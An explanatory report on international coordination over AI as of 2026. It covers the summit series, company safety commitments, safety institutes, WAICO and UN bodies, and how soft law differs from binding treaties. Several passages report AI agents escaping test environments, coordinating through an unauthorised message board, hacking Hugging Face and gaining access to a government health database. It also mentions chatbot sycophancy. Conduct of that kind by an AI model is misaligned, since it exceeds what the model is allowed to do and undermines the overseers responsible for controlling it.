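# International Coordination on AI Development, and Who "All of Humanity" Means in Promises That AI Will Benefit Everyone

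## What do "coordination", "binding" and "all of humanity" mean here?

International coordination on artificial intelligence (AI) means any way in which states adapt what they do about AI to what other states are doing. It ranges from two officials exchanging information to a treaty that lets inspectors into data centres. Almost all coordination so far has been closer to the informal end of that range. Governments have held summits, published principles and founded institutes, but no treaty in force limits how companies build the most capable systems. Some of those companies and the United Nations (UN) have said that AI should benefit all of humanity, some eight billion people.

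*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "frontier AI" for particularly capable general-purpose AI, meaning AI that can do many kinds of task rather than one. *A Frugal AI Framework for India* (2026) lists the main rival definitions. Some compare a model with the best models of the day, as companies did in the safety commitments they made at a 2024 summit in Seoul. Others also consider how dangerous a model is, or measure the compute used in training. Compute is the hardware, software and data centres needed to develop and run AI, and engineers often measure it by the number of arithmetic operations in a training run.

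Anyone drafting a rule has to choose among these. A rule for models "as capable as today's best" will cover different models next year. A compute threshold is easier to apply, but it can miss a very capable model trained with little compute.

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a more ambitious and vaguer idea. Bengio and colleagues define it as a hypothetical AI that equals or surpasses people on all or almost all cognitive tasks. Companies often make promises about AGI rather than products already on sale, so the definition affects what they have promised.

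### Why AI is a matter between states

Very few countries build frontier AI. According to the United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026), institutions in the United States produced 59 notable models in 2025, institutions in China produced 35, and those in the rest of the world produced 13. Private firms produced 91% of the notable models. The United States held 75% of the computing power in the 500 largest known AI clusters, and China held 15%.

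Even the United States does not do this alone. Nvidia, an American company, designs the leading AI chips, but TSMC makes them in East Asia, and its most advanced production depends on lithography machines from ASML in Europe. The panel lists all three steps among those where a single provider has 80% or more of the world market. A government that controls one of these steps has leverage over all the others, and the United States has used its leverage by restricting exports of advanced chips.

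AI products spread across borders much more easily than the means of making them. More than a billion people use conversational AI every week, most of them in countries that had no part in building it. Some developers publish their models' weights, the numbers that a model learns in training, for anyone to download. After that, neither the developer nor any foreign government can see how people use the model or take it back. Models can also cause harm far from where they were tested. The United Nations panel reports that models are more likely to give unsafe answers in languages with little training data than in English, and that safeguards may not fit local habits, for example if a scam in East Africa runs through mobile-money platforms in local languages.

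Companies and their staff can move as well. Simon Chesterman, a legal scholar in Singapore, warns of regulatory arbitrage, in which a firm facing strict rules looks for a more permissive country. A government that acts alone may therefore lose the industry and still face the risk. In *Architecture Without an Architect?*, Chesterman (2026) argues that states still have power because they control markets, infrastructure and chips, but that private firms make many of the most important decisions, such as what to build, how fast, with what safeguards and when to release it.

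Governments can learn about some AI accidents through their own laws. Providers of high-risk AI systems on the European Union (EU) market, for example, will have to report serious incidents. But *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) found that half of its twenty jurisdictions had no binding AI instrument of their own, although two of them, France and Germany, come under EU law. A law about products on the European market also would not ordinarily require a foreign laboratory to report an accident with a model that nobody has yet sold, so Europe needs the other state's cooperation to learn about it.

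### The steps from talk to enforced law

A hypothetical rule might read "report serious AI incidents within 72 hours", where an incident is a failure or misuse of an AI system that could cause harm. The rule's legal force can change a great deal between the first meeting and the last court case, even if its wording stays much the same.

| Step | What happens to the 72-hour rule | Who has a legal duty to report? |
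|---|---|---|
| Meeting | Officials discuss whether fast reporting would help | Nobody |
| Joint declaration | Governments publish a text that welcomes fast reporting | Nobody |
| Voluntary commitment | Companies promise to report within 72 hours | Nobody |
| Technical standard | Experts settle what "serious" means, when the clock starts and what a report contains | Nobody, unless a law or contract refers to the standard |
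| Signed treaty | Ministers sign a text under which each state must report to the others | Nobody yet, though signatories must not undermine the treaty |
| Ratification | A state formally accepts the duty and passes whatever laws it needs at home | Companies in that state, if its new law is already in effect |
| Entry into force | Enough states have ratified for the treaty to take effect | Every state that has ratified |
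| Verification | Other parties gain a way to find out about incidents that a state kept quiet | The same states, which now run a risk of discovery |
| Penalty for breach | A state that hides an incident pays a price | The same states, which now have more to lose |

The order is logical but not required. States can negotiate a treaty without first making a declaration, and a standard may be published years after the law that relies on it.

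A meeting needs a forum, which is any standing or recurring gathering where states, and sometimes companies, discuss AI. A forum may have no power to decide anything. The UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance, for example, admits every country on formally equal terms and aims for common understandings. Discussions in a forum like this can show which governments dislike the 72-hour rule, and why.

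Declarations and voluntary commitments belong to what lawyers call soft law, which states or companies endorse without taking on a legal obligation. A document's name and the sternness of its wording are poor guides to whether it is binding. The United Nations Treaty Collection's *Treaty Reference Guide* explains that states often choose the word "declaration" to signal that they do not mean to bind themselves. But the 1984 Joint Declaration of Britain and China on Hong Kong is a treaty. Under the guide's definition, a treaty must meet four conditions: the parties intend to create legal rights and duties; they are states or international organisations with the power to make treaties; international law governs the text; and the text is in writing.

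On 29 September 2026, President Trump and six companies (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia) signed a one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which calls for "four layers of controls and auditing", including outside evaluators. Basu (2026) reported in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that Trump called it "morally binding" and compared it to a constitution. Companies cannot make treaties, so the accord fails the second test whatever its signatories intended, even though states sometimes call a treaty an "accord". Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, rightly describes it as voluntary.

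A voluntary commitment close to the 72-hour rule already exists. Signatories of the EU's Code of Practice, including Google, Microsoft, Anthropic and OpenAI, commit to track, document and report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office. Bengio and colleagues class the code as non-binding, and companies that have not signed it have made no such commitment.

Soft law can still matter. The states that adopted the Universal Declaration of Human Rights in 1948 did not intend it to bind them, but the United Nations Treaty Collection cites it as a text whose provisions may have reflected customary law, meaning practices that states have come to accept as obligatory, or may have become customary law later. Governments also care about the wording of such texts. The United States and the United Kingdom declined to join the declaration of the Paris AI summit in February 2025, according to *Data Governance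 for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), and they would have had little reason to refuse a text that changed nothing.

The rule cannot work without a technical standard. Suppose a model escapes its test environment on Monday, an engineer notices on Thursday, and managers agree a week later that the event was serious. Without a standard for when the 72 hours begin, a company could count from any of those days and claim it had complied.

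A treaty places the duty on states, and signing is usually not the last step. If a treaty requires ratification, a state that signs it shows that it is willing to continue toward ratification, and must refrain in good faith from acts that would defeat the treaty's purpose. A state that had signed but not ratified the 72-hour treaty would not yet have to report anything, but the other signatories could fairly complain if it made disclosing incidents to foreigners a crime for companies.

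Ratification is how a state consents to be bound by a treaty. The gap between signature and ratification gives a government time to win approval at home and pass the laws the treaty calls for. An AI treaty would depend mostly on those laws, because international law mostly addresses governments, while the incidents happen inside companies. A state can report an incident within 72 hours only if a company has told it about the incident. Chesterman finds this limit in the Global Digital Compact, a non-binding text on digital policy that UN members adopted in 2024. The states made commitments about their own legislation but only "call[ed] on" technology companies to respect human rights.

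A treaty with many parties typically enters into force once a fixed number of states have ratified it, and it then binds only those states. The Council of Europe, a human-rights organisation separate from the EU, set that number at five for its convention on AI. *What Does AI Success Look Like?* (2026) reports that eighteen countries and the EU had signed the convention by March 2026, but that it still bound none of them.

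States can move faster, as they did after the Chernobyl reactor exploded in April 1986. They negotiated a real counterpart to the 72-hour rule, the *1986 Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident*, under which a state where a nuclear accident occurs must "forthwith notify" other states, directly or through the International Atomic Energy Agency. According to the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's *Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident (Early Notification Convention)*, states adopted the text on 26 September 1986, it entered into force 31 days later, and it now has 136 parties. The drafters could limit the duty to accidents whose radioactive release might cross a border and matter for another state's safety, and physicists knew how to measure that. AI negotiators lack this advantage because nobody has an equally clear test for an AI incident.

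Verification is how one party checks that another is keeping the agreement. Reporting rules are hard to verify because a state that reports nothing may have had no incidents or may be hiding them. Other countries can detect a reactor accident from its fallout, as Sweden did with Chernobyl before Moscow announced the explosion, but a misbehaving model may leave traces only in a company's own logs. The United Nations panel notes that even national officials mostly see the test data that developers choose to share. A foreign inspector would start with even less information. A treaty could create a body with powers of inspection in every member state, modelled on the treaties on nuclear and chemical weapons. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) treats this as one of several possible arrangements, and warns that such a body needs quite different things from the hardware than a domestic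 regulator does.

A penalty is the last step, and the one that states are slowest to accept. A regulator can fine a company, but no comparable authority stands over states, so the other parties to a treaty have to impose any penalty themselves. Under the 72-hour treaty, they might stop sharing their own incident reports with a state that hid one, or restrict its supply of chips. Whether they would do so to a powerful state is a political question that can't be settled in the treaty text.

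### Who acts for humanity?

Most of these steps concern what states owe one another. Universal-benefit claims are promises, addressed to everyone, that AI will benefit all of humanity, and they come from companies as well as international bodies. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, describes its mission as ensuring that AGI "benefits all of humanity". It describes AGI as AI systems "generally smarter than humans", which is looser than the definition Bengio and colleagues use, and it doesn't specify in that sentence what would count as a benefit. *UN Scientific Panel Warns of AI Concentration But UN's Vision Entrenches It* (McNeil, 2026) quotes a similar commitment in the UN's Global Digital Compact, to "enhance international governance of AI for the benefit of humanity".

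A claim to act for humanity connects coordination with universal benefit, because both a forum and a company can make it. It is fair to ask either of them who authorised it and whom it has left out.

The UN has a respectable answer to the first question because its member states set up the Global Dialogue and can all take part in it on formally equal terms. But governments do not always speak for their people. The Center on International Cooperation's *The UN Has Built a Universal Forum for AI Governance* (2026) says that the inclusiveness that gives the process its legitimacy also makes agreement on substance harder. Smaller groups agree more easily but leave more people out. In 2024 the UN looked at the seven most important international AI initiatives and found that only the seven members of the G7 group of rich democracies belonged to all of them, while about a hundred states belonged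 to none.

A company is in nearly the opposite position. Its directors can decide to train a model and start the next day. Their authority comes from founders, investors and the company law of one country, and people around the world had no vote in choosing them. Users arguably give a company some authority to offer a product when they choose it, but much less to take the risks of building the next model, which fall on people who have never used the current one.

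So power over frontier AI is greatest among the firms, which have the weakest claim to speak for everyone, and least among the bodies with the best claim. Words like "humanity" and "we" can hide this mismatch. Chesterman counted more than 400 uses of "we" in a book on global AI governance by the legal scholar Matthijs Maas, some of them in calls for "us" to get governance right. That "we" includes a G7 minister, the head of an AI company and a farmer in a country that belongs to none of the seven initiatives, but only the minister and the company head can do much about how AI is governed.

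## Which forums do smaller groups of states use, and what have they produced?

The best known of the smaller forums is a series of summits that the British government began at Bletchley Park in November 2023. The series has no charter or permanent staff. Each host chooses the guests and the theme, and negotiates a text that guests can decline to sign. The summits' focus has therefore varied considerably with their hosts' interests.

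### From Bletchley to New Delhi

Britain wanted the Bletchley meeting to discuss AI disasters. Twenty-eight countries, including the United States and China, joined the EU in endorsing the Bletchley Declaration, which recognised a potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from the most capable models. They promised to study the risks together and make policy separately, but took on no legal duties. The meeting's diplomatic success was getting American and Chinese ministers to endorse the same text. However, on the second day, a smaller group of governments, which did not include China, agreed with leading companies that states should have a role in testing new models before and after release.

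The Bletchley summit had two lasting results. Britain and the United States each set up an AI safety institute, a government body that tests models and studies their risks. The participants also backed a scientific review led by the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, which became the International AI Safety Report.

South Korea and Britain hosted the next summit, in Seoul in May 2024. Leaders of ten countries and the EU adopted a declaration that made innovation and inclusiveness goals alongside safety. Ministers from 27 countries and the EU agreed to work on identifying the point at which a model's risks become severe. China signed neither text. The summit's most specific product was a set of written safety commitments from companies.

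France renamed the event the AI Action Summit when it hosted in February 2025, with India as co-chair. The Paris statement dealt mainly with access to AI, jobs, energy use and AI in the public interest. About sixty countries and organisations signed it, this time including China, but the United States and Britain refused. Vice-President JD Vance told the summit that "hand-wringing about safety" would not win the AI future and warned against heavy regulation, while the British government complained that the text lacked practical clarity on global governance and included too little on national security. At the summit, governments, foundations and companies also put an initial $400 million into Current AI, a foundation for public-interest AI.

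India hosted the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi in February 2026. It was the first of these summits held in a developing country and drew the broadest support, with 88 countries and international organisations endorsing the declaration, including the United States, Britain and China. The declaration focused on spreading AI's benefits through skills, shared tools and wider access to computing power, and it described its initiatives as voluntary. The United States could therefore sign it without changing its position. Michael Kratsios, who led the American delegation, said at the summit, "We totally reject global governance of AI." Companies also made new promises to publish aggregated data on how people use AI and to test their models in more languages. Switzerland is due to host the next summit in Geneva in 2027.

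The number of endorsements roughly tripled between Bletchley and New Delhi, while endorsers agreed to do less about dangerous models. Access is a reasonable first concern for a government whose citizens have little access to AI, and testing in more languages addresses a real weakness in current safeguards. But the later summits didn't build on the Seoul ministers' work on severe risks, and no summit since Seoul has obtained as demanding a promise from companies.

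### Have companies kept the Seoul commitments?

Sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, and four joined later. They included OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic, as well as Zhipu from China, Mistral from France and G42 from the United Arab Emirates. Each promised to publish a safety framework before the Paris summit. In it, the company had to set thresholds, which are levels of risk it would consider intolerable unless reduced. It also had to explain how it would tell whether a model was near a threshold. Each company promised "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if it could not keep the risk below its thresholds.

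Publication is the easiest part to check. By the end of 2025, METR, a research group that evaluates AI models, had counted published frameworks from twelve of the twenty signatories. Several of the twelve, including Meta, Microsoft and Amazon, published theirs only days before the Paris summit. Elon Musk's company xAI came to the summit with a draft and took about six months to publish the final version, which it had promised within three.

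Companies also promised to be open about how they applied their frameworks. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 and published its first safety documentation for the model some weeks later. Sixty British parliamentarians accused the company of breaking its Seoul promise, and Google replied that it was meeting its commitments. Nobody had the authority to settle the dispute. The commitments set no deadline for this documentation, and Google could argue that an early release labelled "experimental" did not count.

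The promise to stop is much harder to assess, because each company writes its own threshold, decides whether a model has crossed it, and can change the framework afterwards. In April 2025, OpenAI revised its framework to let itself relax some safeguards if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable protection. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped an earlier pledge to halt training unilaterally, arguing in part that a company that stopped alone would leave the field to less careful ones. Neither change clearly breaks the Seoul text, but both show how little a self-written threshold restrains a company that is worried about its competitors. An agreement between states might solve that problem, but a company promise probably can't.

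The commitments still had some effect. Before Seoul, only a few developers had published such frameworks. When lawmakers in California and officials in the EU later required large developers to write them, they had existing examples to work from.

### The network of safety institutes

After Bletchley, other governments founded institutes like the British and American ones, and in Seoul they agreed to link the institutes in a network. The network, which did not include China, first met in San Francisco in November 2024 with ten members: Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States.

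The most practical work the institutes do together is testing. If British and Japanese testers give the same model different scores, neither government can rely on the other's results, so the institutes have tried running the same tests jointly.

- In the first exercise, in late 2024, the institutes tested Llama 3.1, a model whose weights Meta had published. Small differences in how testers ran the model could affect its scores.
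- A second exercise, which Singapore helped lead, covered two models in ten languages, including Kiswahili, Telugu and Farsi. Safeguards tended to be somewhat weaker outside English, and people had to check the work of the AI systems that graded the answers.
- The third, in July 2025, dealt with agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks such as sending messages or running code. Testers looked for leaks of private information, fraud and cyberattacks. They found that they needed to examine the steps an agent took as well as its final result.

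These exercises improve the science of testing but are not international inspections. The first two used models that anyone could download, and the network cannot force a company to hand over an unreleased one.

The word "safety" has disappeared from the names of the British and American institutes and of the network they belong to. Britain's institute became the AI Security Institute in February 2025, and the American one became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation that June. In December 2025 the members renamed the network the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, with Britain as coordinator and the same ten members. The new name is fairly accurate, since measurement is what the members have managed to do together. The change also helped keep the United States in the group when its government disliked talk of AI safety.

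### The G7 and the OECD

The G7's Hiroshima AI Process, which began under Japan's presidency in 2023, produced a voluntary code of conduct for developers of advanced AI. Its eleven points include testing, security and the labelling of AI-generated content. Several dozen governments outside the G7 support the process through a Friends Group.

Unlike most forums, the G7 gave companies a common form for reporting what they had done. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a body of mostly rich democracies, opened the scheme in February 2025, and twenty organisations published answers in the first round. Readers can compare how developers test for dangerous capabilities and see which answers are vague. But participation is voluntary and nobody audits the forms, so the scheme works best on companies that already care about their reputation.

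The OECD adopted its own AI principles in 2019 and updated them in 2024. Forty-seven adherents have endorsed them, including the EU and countries outside the OECD such as Brazil and Egypt. The principles are broad (for instance, AI should respect human rights and be robust and secure) and non-binding. Their influence has come mostly through their vocabulary. The drafters of both the EU's AI Act and the Council of Europe's convention based their definitions of an AI system on the OECD's, which makes it easier for lawyers in different countries to know that their laws cover the same thing.

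### China's World AI Cooperation Organization

China has taken a more formal approach. In July 2025, Premier Li Qiang proposed a world AI cooperation organisation in Shanghai, together with a thirteen-point plan for AI governance (Carnegie Endowment, 2026). On 16 July 2026, representatives of 29 countries signed an agreement to establish the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO), based in Shanghai. UN Secretary-General António Guterres attended the ceremony.

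The Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026) describes an independent intergovernmental organisation that follows the purposes of the UN Charter and is supposed to guide AI in "a beneficial, safe and fair direction for the benefit of all humanity". The aims of a treaty now include the claim of universal benefit, although an aim this broad gives no particular party a basis for demanding anything.

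#### Who has joined

The original 29 signatories were thirteen Asian countries (counting Russia), ten African, four Latin American and two European (Belarus and Serbia). According to Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026), eight more signed on 30 and 31 July: Brunei, Dominica, Georgia, Iran, Sudan, Tanzania, Togo and Vietnam. By November, China counted 38 founding members.

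SESEC's *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation* (2026), a briefing from a European project that follows Chinese standards policy, lists 37 members of WAICO, China's new AI governance body. None is a G7 or EU country. India also stayed out, as Outlook Business' *China's New AI Governance Body Explained* noted, while Brazil, South Africa, Indonesia and Malaysia joined. SESEC cites a Chinese estimate that the 37 cover nearly half of the world's territory and population. The estimate overstates their share of the population. They have roughly 3.3 billion people, or about 40% of the total, and more than two-fifths of them live in China.

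Some WAICO members also take part in other international efforts on AI. Kenya belongs to both WAICO and the network of safety institutes, and Brazil has endorsed the OECD principles. China has encouraged this. *世界人工智能合作组织未来将重点开展三方面工作* (2026), a report from the state broadcaster CCTV News, assured governments that membership would not affect their cooperation with others.

#### What it can do

A Council makes decisions and a Secretariat carries them out. According to SESEC, any state may join, and the Council can create working groups and admit non-member states and international organisations as observers. In August the organisation was still deciding on its leadership.

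No signatory had ratified the WAICO agreement by July, though many reports that month described the organisation as already established. China became the first to ratify it on 6 November, through the *全国人民代表大会常务委员会关于批准《关于成立世界人工智能合作组织的协定》的决定* (2026), a decision of the NPC Standing Committee, which acts for China's parliament between full sessions. Three days later, foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun said that China would keep working to bring the organisation into operation (Cao and Sun, 2026, *外交部：欢迎并期待更多国家加入世界人工智能合作组织*).

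WAICO may not restrict anyone's AI even once it is running. CCTV News reported that joining would bring no "unnecessary" constraints on a member's AI development, and neither CCTV nor the foreign ministry described any power to inspect laboratories or penalise a member. The treaty seems to bind states to an organisation while leaving them free to build whatever models they like.

The organisation's planned work is mostly practical. CCTV News listed training and joint research for developing countries, a service to match countries that need AI with those that can supply it, and support for the UN's role. RCC's *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026), from a communications body of post-Soviet states, also lists harmonising technical standards among the new organisation's main functions. Standards may matter more than declarations, because a health ministry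 that builds its records system to a Chinese specification will find it cheaper to buy its next product from a company that uses the same specification.

The clearest promise so far comes from China itself rather than from WAICO. China Economic Review's *China establishes AI governing body with 29 founding nations* (2026) reported that President Xi Jinping offered developing countries 5,000 training places over five years. That is an average of 1,000 a year for the whole developing world, which is small compared with the stated aim. China plans to provide the places through cooperation centres with groups such as the African Union and the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN), according to Chatham House's *China, Kimi K3 and WAICO* (2026).

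#### How supporters and sceptics read it

Supporters of WAICO point to the countries left out of other forums. Economic Daily's *人工智能全球治理重在行动* (2026), a commentary in a Chinese state newspaper, argues that AI governance is fragmented, lags behind the technology and badly under-represents developing countries. Tsinghua CISS (2026), a research centre at a Beijing university, presents WAICO as a stronger voice for those countries. This argument has force whatever China's motives are. The G7 will not admit Ethiopia, and a summit invitation lasts only a few days, while a member of WAICO should have a permanent place in an organisation.

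WAICO could also bring material benefits by joining scattered projects into a steadier network with training and finance. Eco-Business' *China-led AI bloc could narrow digital divide, expand global influence* describes one such project, a China–ASEAN centre that connects Chinese technology with needs in healthcare, farming and transport. But an analyst quoted in the article expects friction with Pax Silica, an American-led group concerned with the supply of chips and other AI inputs, and fears that poorer countries will be pressured to choose a side.

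The most sceptical assessments concern China's influence over the rules. In CEIAS's *China's World AI Cooperation Organization and the future of AI governance* (2026), a Slovak think tank's collection of expert views, Michael Caster of the free-expression group ARTICLE 19 describes WAICO as one of several parallel institutions through which Beijing promotes "cyber sovereignty". Caster takes this to mean state control over information with little regard for human rights law. WAICO could promote it without replacing other forums, by training officials and building habits that members then carry into UN negotiations. Chatham House raises a related doubt about China's call to keep AI under human control, which in China effectively means control by Communist Party bodies. Caster nonetheless judges China's bid for leadership "more aspirational than impactful" so far.

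On the present evidence, Veronika Blablová, a researcher at CEIAS, regards WAICO mostly as an umbrella for work that China already does with individual countries, and thinks it may be a mistake to see it mainly as a maker of norms. Blablová expects Chinese standards to spread more through cheap models and infrastructure than through documents. The economist Alicia García Herrero, writing in the same collection, sees a commercial strategy to make Chinese open-weight models the world's default, with the flaw that companies have trouble charging much for models they give away.

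Blablová's account fits the known facts best, since China has announced training and cooperation centres but WAICO has not yet published any rules. Some leading Chinese models are easier to "jailbreak" (trick into ignoring their safeguards) than comparable Western ones. Blablová argues that people well outside China would be safer if WAICO led its members to demand better testing of the models they adopt, a benefit that critics of China tend to overlook. The published plans do not commit WAICO to doing this.

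| Forum | Who took part | What they agreed | Does it bind? | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley, 2023 | 28 countries and the EU | Declaration on AI risks | No | Safety institutes and an international scientific report |
| Seoul, 2024 | 27 countries and the EU at ministerial level; 20 companies in the end | Government statements and company safety commitments | No | 12 companies had published frameworks by the end of 2025 |
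| Paris, 2025 | About 60 signatories, without the US and UK | Statement on inclusive and sustainable AI | No | Current AI foundation |
| New Delhi, 2026 | 88 countries and organisations | Declaration on access and impact | No | Geneva summit due in 2027 |
| Network of safety institutes | 9 countries and the EU | Cooperation on testing | No | Three joint exercises by July 2025 |
| G7 Hiroshima Process | G7, with a wider Friends Group | Code of conduct for developers | No | Public company reports, without audits |
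| OECD principles | 47 adherents | Broad principles for AI | No | Shared definition of an AI system |
| WAICO | 38 founding members | Treaty creating an organisation | On states that ratify, once in force; no known limits on AI models | China ratified in November 2026 |

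## What has the United Nations set up, and what can it decide?

The United Nations is the one forum open to the hundred or so states that belong to none of the main smaller initiatives. It has done most of its work on AI through the General Assembly, where each of the 193 members has one vote. The Assembly can create a body, fund it and appoint its members, but it can only recommend what states should do about AI. The Security Council, which has fifteen members, can make decisions that bind every UN member, although any of the five permanent members (Britain, China, France, Russia and the United States) can veto them.

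In 2024 the UN General Assembly adopted two general resolutions on civilian AI, both without a vote. The United States led the first, on safe and trustworthy AI, and China led the second, on helping developing countries build AI skills and infrastructure. That September, members adopted the Global Digital Compact, in which they agreed to set up a scientific panel and a regular dialogue on AI. They settled the details eleven months later in the Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities* (2025), usually called Resolution 79/325, also adopted without a vote.

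Neither the panel nor the dialogue may deal with military AI. In a June 2025 draft of the United Nations' *Terms of Reference and Modalities* (2025), the words "non-military domain" described only the Compact, but by the July draft negotiators had extended them to the panel and the dialogue. The limit is awkward because a hospital and an army can use the same model. The Assembly discusses military AI separately and has adopted resolutions on autonomous weapons and on AI's implications for international security.

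### The Scientific Panel

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has forty members, who serve three-year terms as individuals, not as government representatives. They review existing research and publish one summary report a year, with shorter briefs when they see a need. UN Secretary-General António Guterres recommended the forty from more than 2,600 candidates, according to Digital Watch's *UN General Assembly appoints experts to the Independent International Scientific Panel*. Candidates had to disclose conflicts of interest, and UN employees could not apply. No more than two members may share a nationality, so the United States and China can hold at most four seats between them, although institutions in those two countries produced most of the notable AI models of 2025.

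The Assembly appointed the panel on 12 February 2026 by 117 votes to 2, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members*. The United States, which had asked for the vote, voted against, as did Paraguay. Tunisia and Ukraine abstained, and the other 72 members recorded no vote. The American delegate called the panel and the dialogue a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence" and told the UN to concentrate on its core missions, including peace and security. Ukraine supported the panel but objected to a Russian nominee because, the Ukrainian delegate said, he managed a leading state-owned bank. Britain asked the new members to publish rules for how they would use evidence and handle disagreements.

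The panel wrote its preliminary report in about three months, in time for the July dialogue. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) summarises several of the report's other findings. The experts estimated that the capacity of AI agents to carry out software tasks was doubling every four to seven months, while reliable ways to control them lagged behind. They documented links between severe mental-health harms and sycophancy, the tendency of chatbots to flatter users and agree with them. They also argued that a country is on the wrong side of the AI divide if it cannot influence how AI develops, even if its people can use the products. Finally, they observed that governments need evidence before they act, but that by the time the evidence is clear it may be too late.

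The panel made no policy recommendations. The Assembly had asked for reports that were "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive", and the co-chairs, Yoshua Bengio and the Filipino journalist Maria Ressa, argued that recommendations would politicise the evidence. The IPCC, the UN-backed climate panel, follows the same principle, but governments approve its summaries line by line. Resolution 79/325 gives them no such right over the AI panel's reports. Governments therefore can't weaken the text, though they may find it easier to ignore a report they never approved.

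In September the panel published a brief on AI agents. According to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026), the brief recounts an incident that July in which agents built by OpenAI broke out of their test environments, coordinated through an unauthorised message board and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. A brief like this gives every government the same account of an accident, including governments with no AI experts of their own. However, the panel's mandate is to analyse existing research, and it has no power to investigate or to make a company hand over its logs.

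### The first Global Dialogue

The Global Dialogue on AI Governance is a yearly meeting of up to two days that alternates between Geneva and New York. Governments, companies, researchers and campaigners take part. Two co-chairs, one from a developed country and one from a developing country, then write a summary, which is not binding.

The first Dialogue met in Geneva on 6–7 July 2026. CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs' Summary finally published* reports more than 3,000 participants, including delegations from 163 countries and over sixty ministers. *Dialogue as Governance* (2026), a post on the European Journal of International Law's blog, EJIL: Talk!, reports more than 4,200 participants from nearly 170 states. On either count, more than twenty UN members did not attend, although the meeting was open to all of them.

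The organisers had spent six months consulting beforehand and received over 1,500 written submissions. Governments were the only group to rank capacity-building first, according to Tanner and colleagues, while most other groups put safety first. Capacity-building means giving countries the skills, computing power and institutions to use and govern AI. Many governments badly need these things. Capacity-building is also easy for diplomats to agree on because it doesn't require any government to restrict its own companies.

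The sessions covered AI's opportunities and effects, the divide between countries, safe and trustworthy AI, and human rights and oversight. The United States took part only at working level, and its representative, a White House adviser, talked about adoption, economic growth and liberty. The EU's representative warned against a race to the bottom and asked for a credible, independent scientific baseline.

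Guterres told the opening session that AI should be "built by humanity, with humanity, and for all humanity" (Hickok, Rotenberg and colleagues, 2026, *A Defining Moment for the United Nations and the Future of AI*). This is more demanding than a promise that everyone will benefit, which a company could in principle keep even if only a few thousand people in two countries built the AI. Guterres also announced a Global Fund for AI, a capacity-building network, a child-safety pledge and an initiative on environmental transparency. But a Secretary-General cannot require governments to pay into a fund or companies to sign a pledge.

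The Estonian co-chair, Rein Tammsaar, similarly hoped that the UN would start turning AI into "a global public good that benefits all of humanity", according to IT-Online. In economics, nobody can be excluded from using a public good, whereas companies sell access to their best models.

### Where the statements agreed and split

The co-chairs published their 18-page summary on 8 September. The UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* sets out the four "areas of emerging convergence" they found:

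- AI has great promise for development, if countries weigh its risks and build capacity as well as access.
- Gaps in computing power, data, skills and institutions still determine which countries can develop, govern and benefit from AI.
- Developers and governments must consider human rights, and especially the protection of children, throughout an AI system's life.
- No single government, company or institution can govern AI alone, and the UN is a distinctive place to bring them together.

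Governments would probably not object to much of this or have to change their laws because of it. The co-chairs acknowledged that views still differed on the "scope, priorities and institutional forms of AI governance", which are most of what negotiators would need to settle.

The delegations' statements suggest that even their agreement on human rights is limited. Legal scholars Yohannes Eneyew Ayalew, José-Miguel Bello y Villarino and Fleur Johns compared the statements for EJIL: Talk! and found that the EU, Australia and Uruguay explicitly called for AI grounded in human rights law. The Group of 77 and China, the UN's main bloc of developing countries, did not mention human rights, dignity or freedom. Neither did Japan, Türkiye or a group of states that promotes capacity-building. The scholars conclude that countries are divided over a rights-based approach.

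The split only partly follows the line between rich democracies and other countries. Japan is an exception among rich democracies. Uruguay belongs to the Group of 77 and spoke for it in the February debate, but its own statement in Geneva invoked human rights. A bloc's statement contains only what all its members can accept, so the Group's omission of human rights shows a lack of agreement among its members more than a shared rejection.

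Access to the technology, and the ability to set conditions on it, kept recurring as a theme across these divisions. The scholars think the Dialogue could produce commitments on this theme because it fits the UN's work on development. They are less hopeful about commitments on risks to peace and security, since the statements contained little about which forum should deal with them.

### The Security Council takes up frontier AI

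Britain convened the Security Council's first formal meeting on AI in July 2023, and the United States convened the second in December 2024, according to Security Council Report's *September 2025 Monthly Forecast* (2025). On 23 September 2026, France used its turn as Council president to hold the first meeting specifically about safety risks from increasingly capable AI, including the loss of human control. France argued that the Council should address the subject because AI makes dangerous cyber, biological and chemical expertise easier to obtain. The same day, Australia's prime minister disclosed that an OpenAI agent had gained access to a government database of health statistics.

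Four guests addressed the Council: Bengio, Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Clément Delangue of Hugging Face. According to Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026), all four wanted international arrangements for reporting or disclosing AI incidents, similar to the hypothetical 72-hour rule. Altman also said that companies should not build systems without strong evidence that they can keep them safe. Amodei proposed narrow agreements that every state could support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons, and ways to verify what states promise. Delangue worried more about a gap in power between a few companies and countries and everyone else, and asked for wider use of open-source AI.

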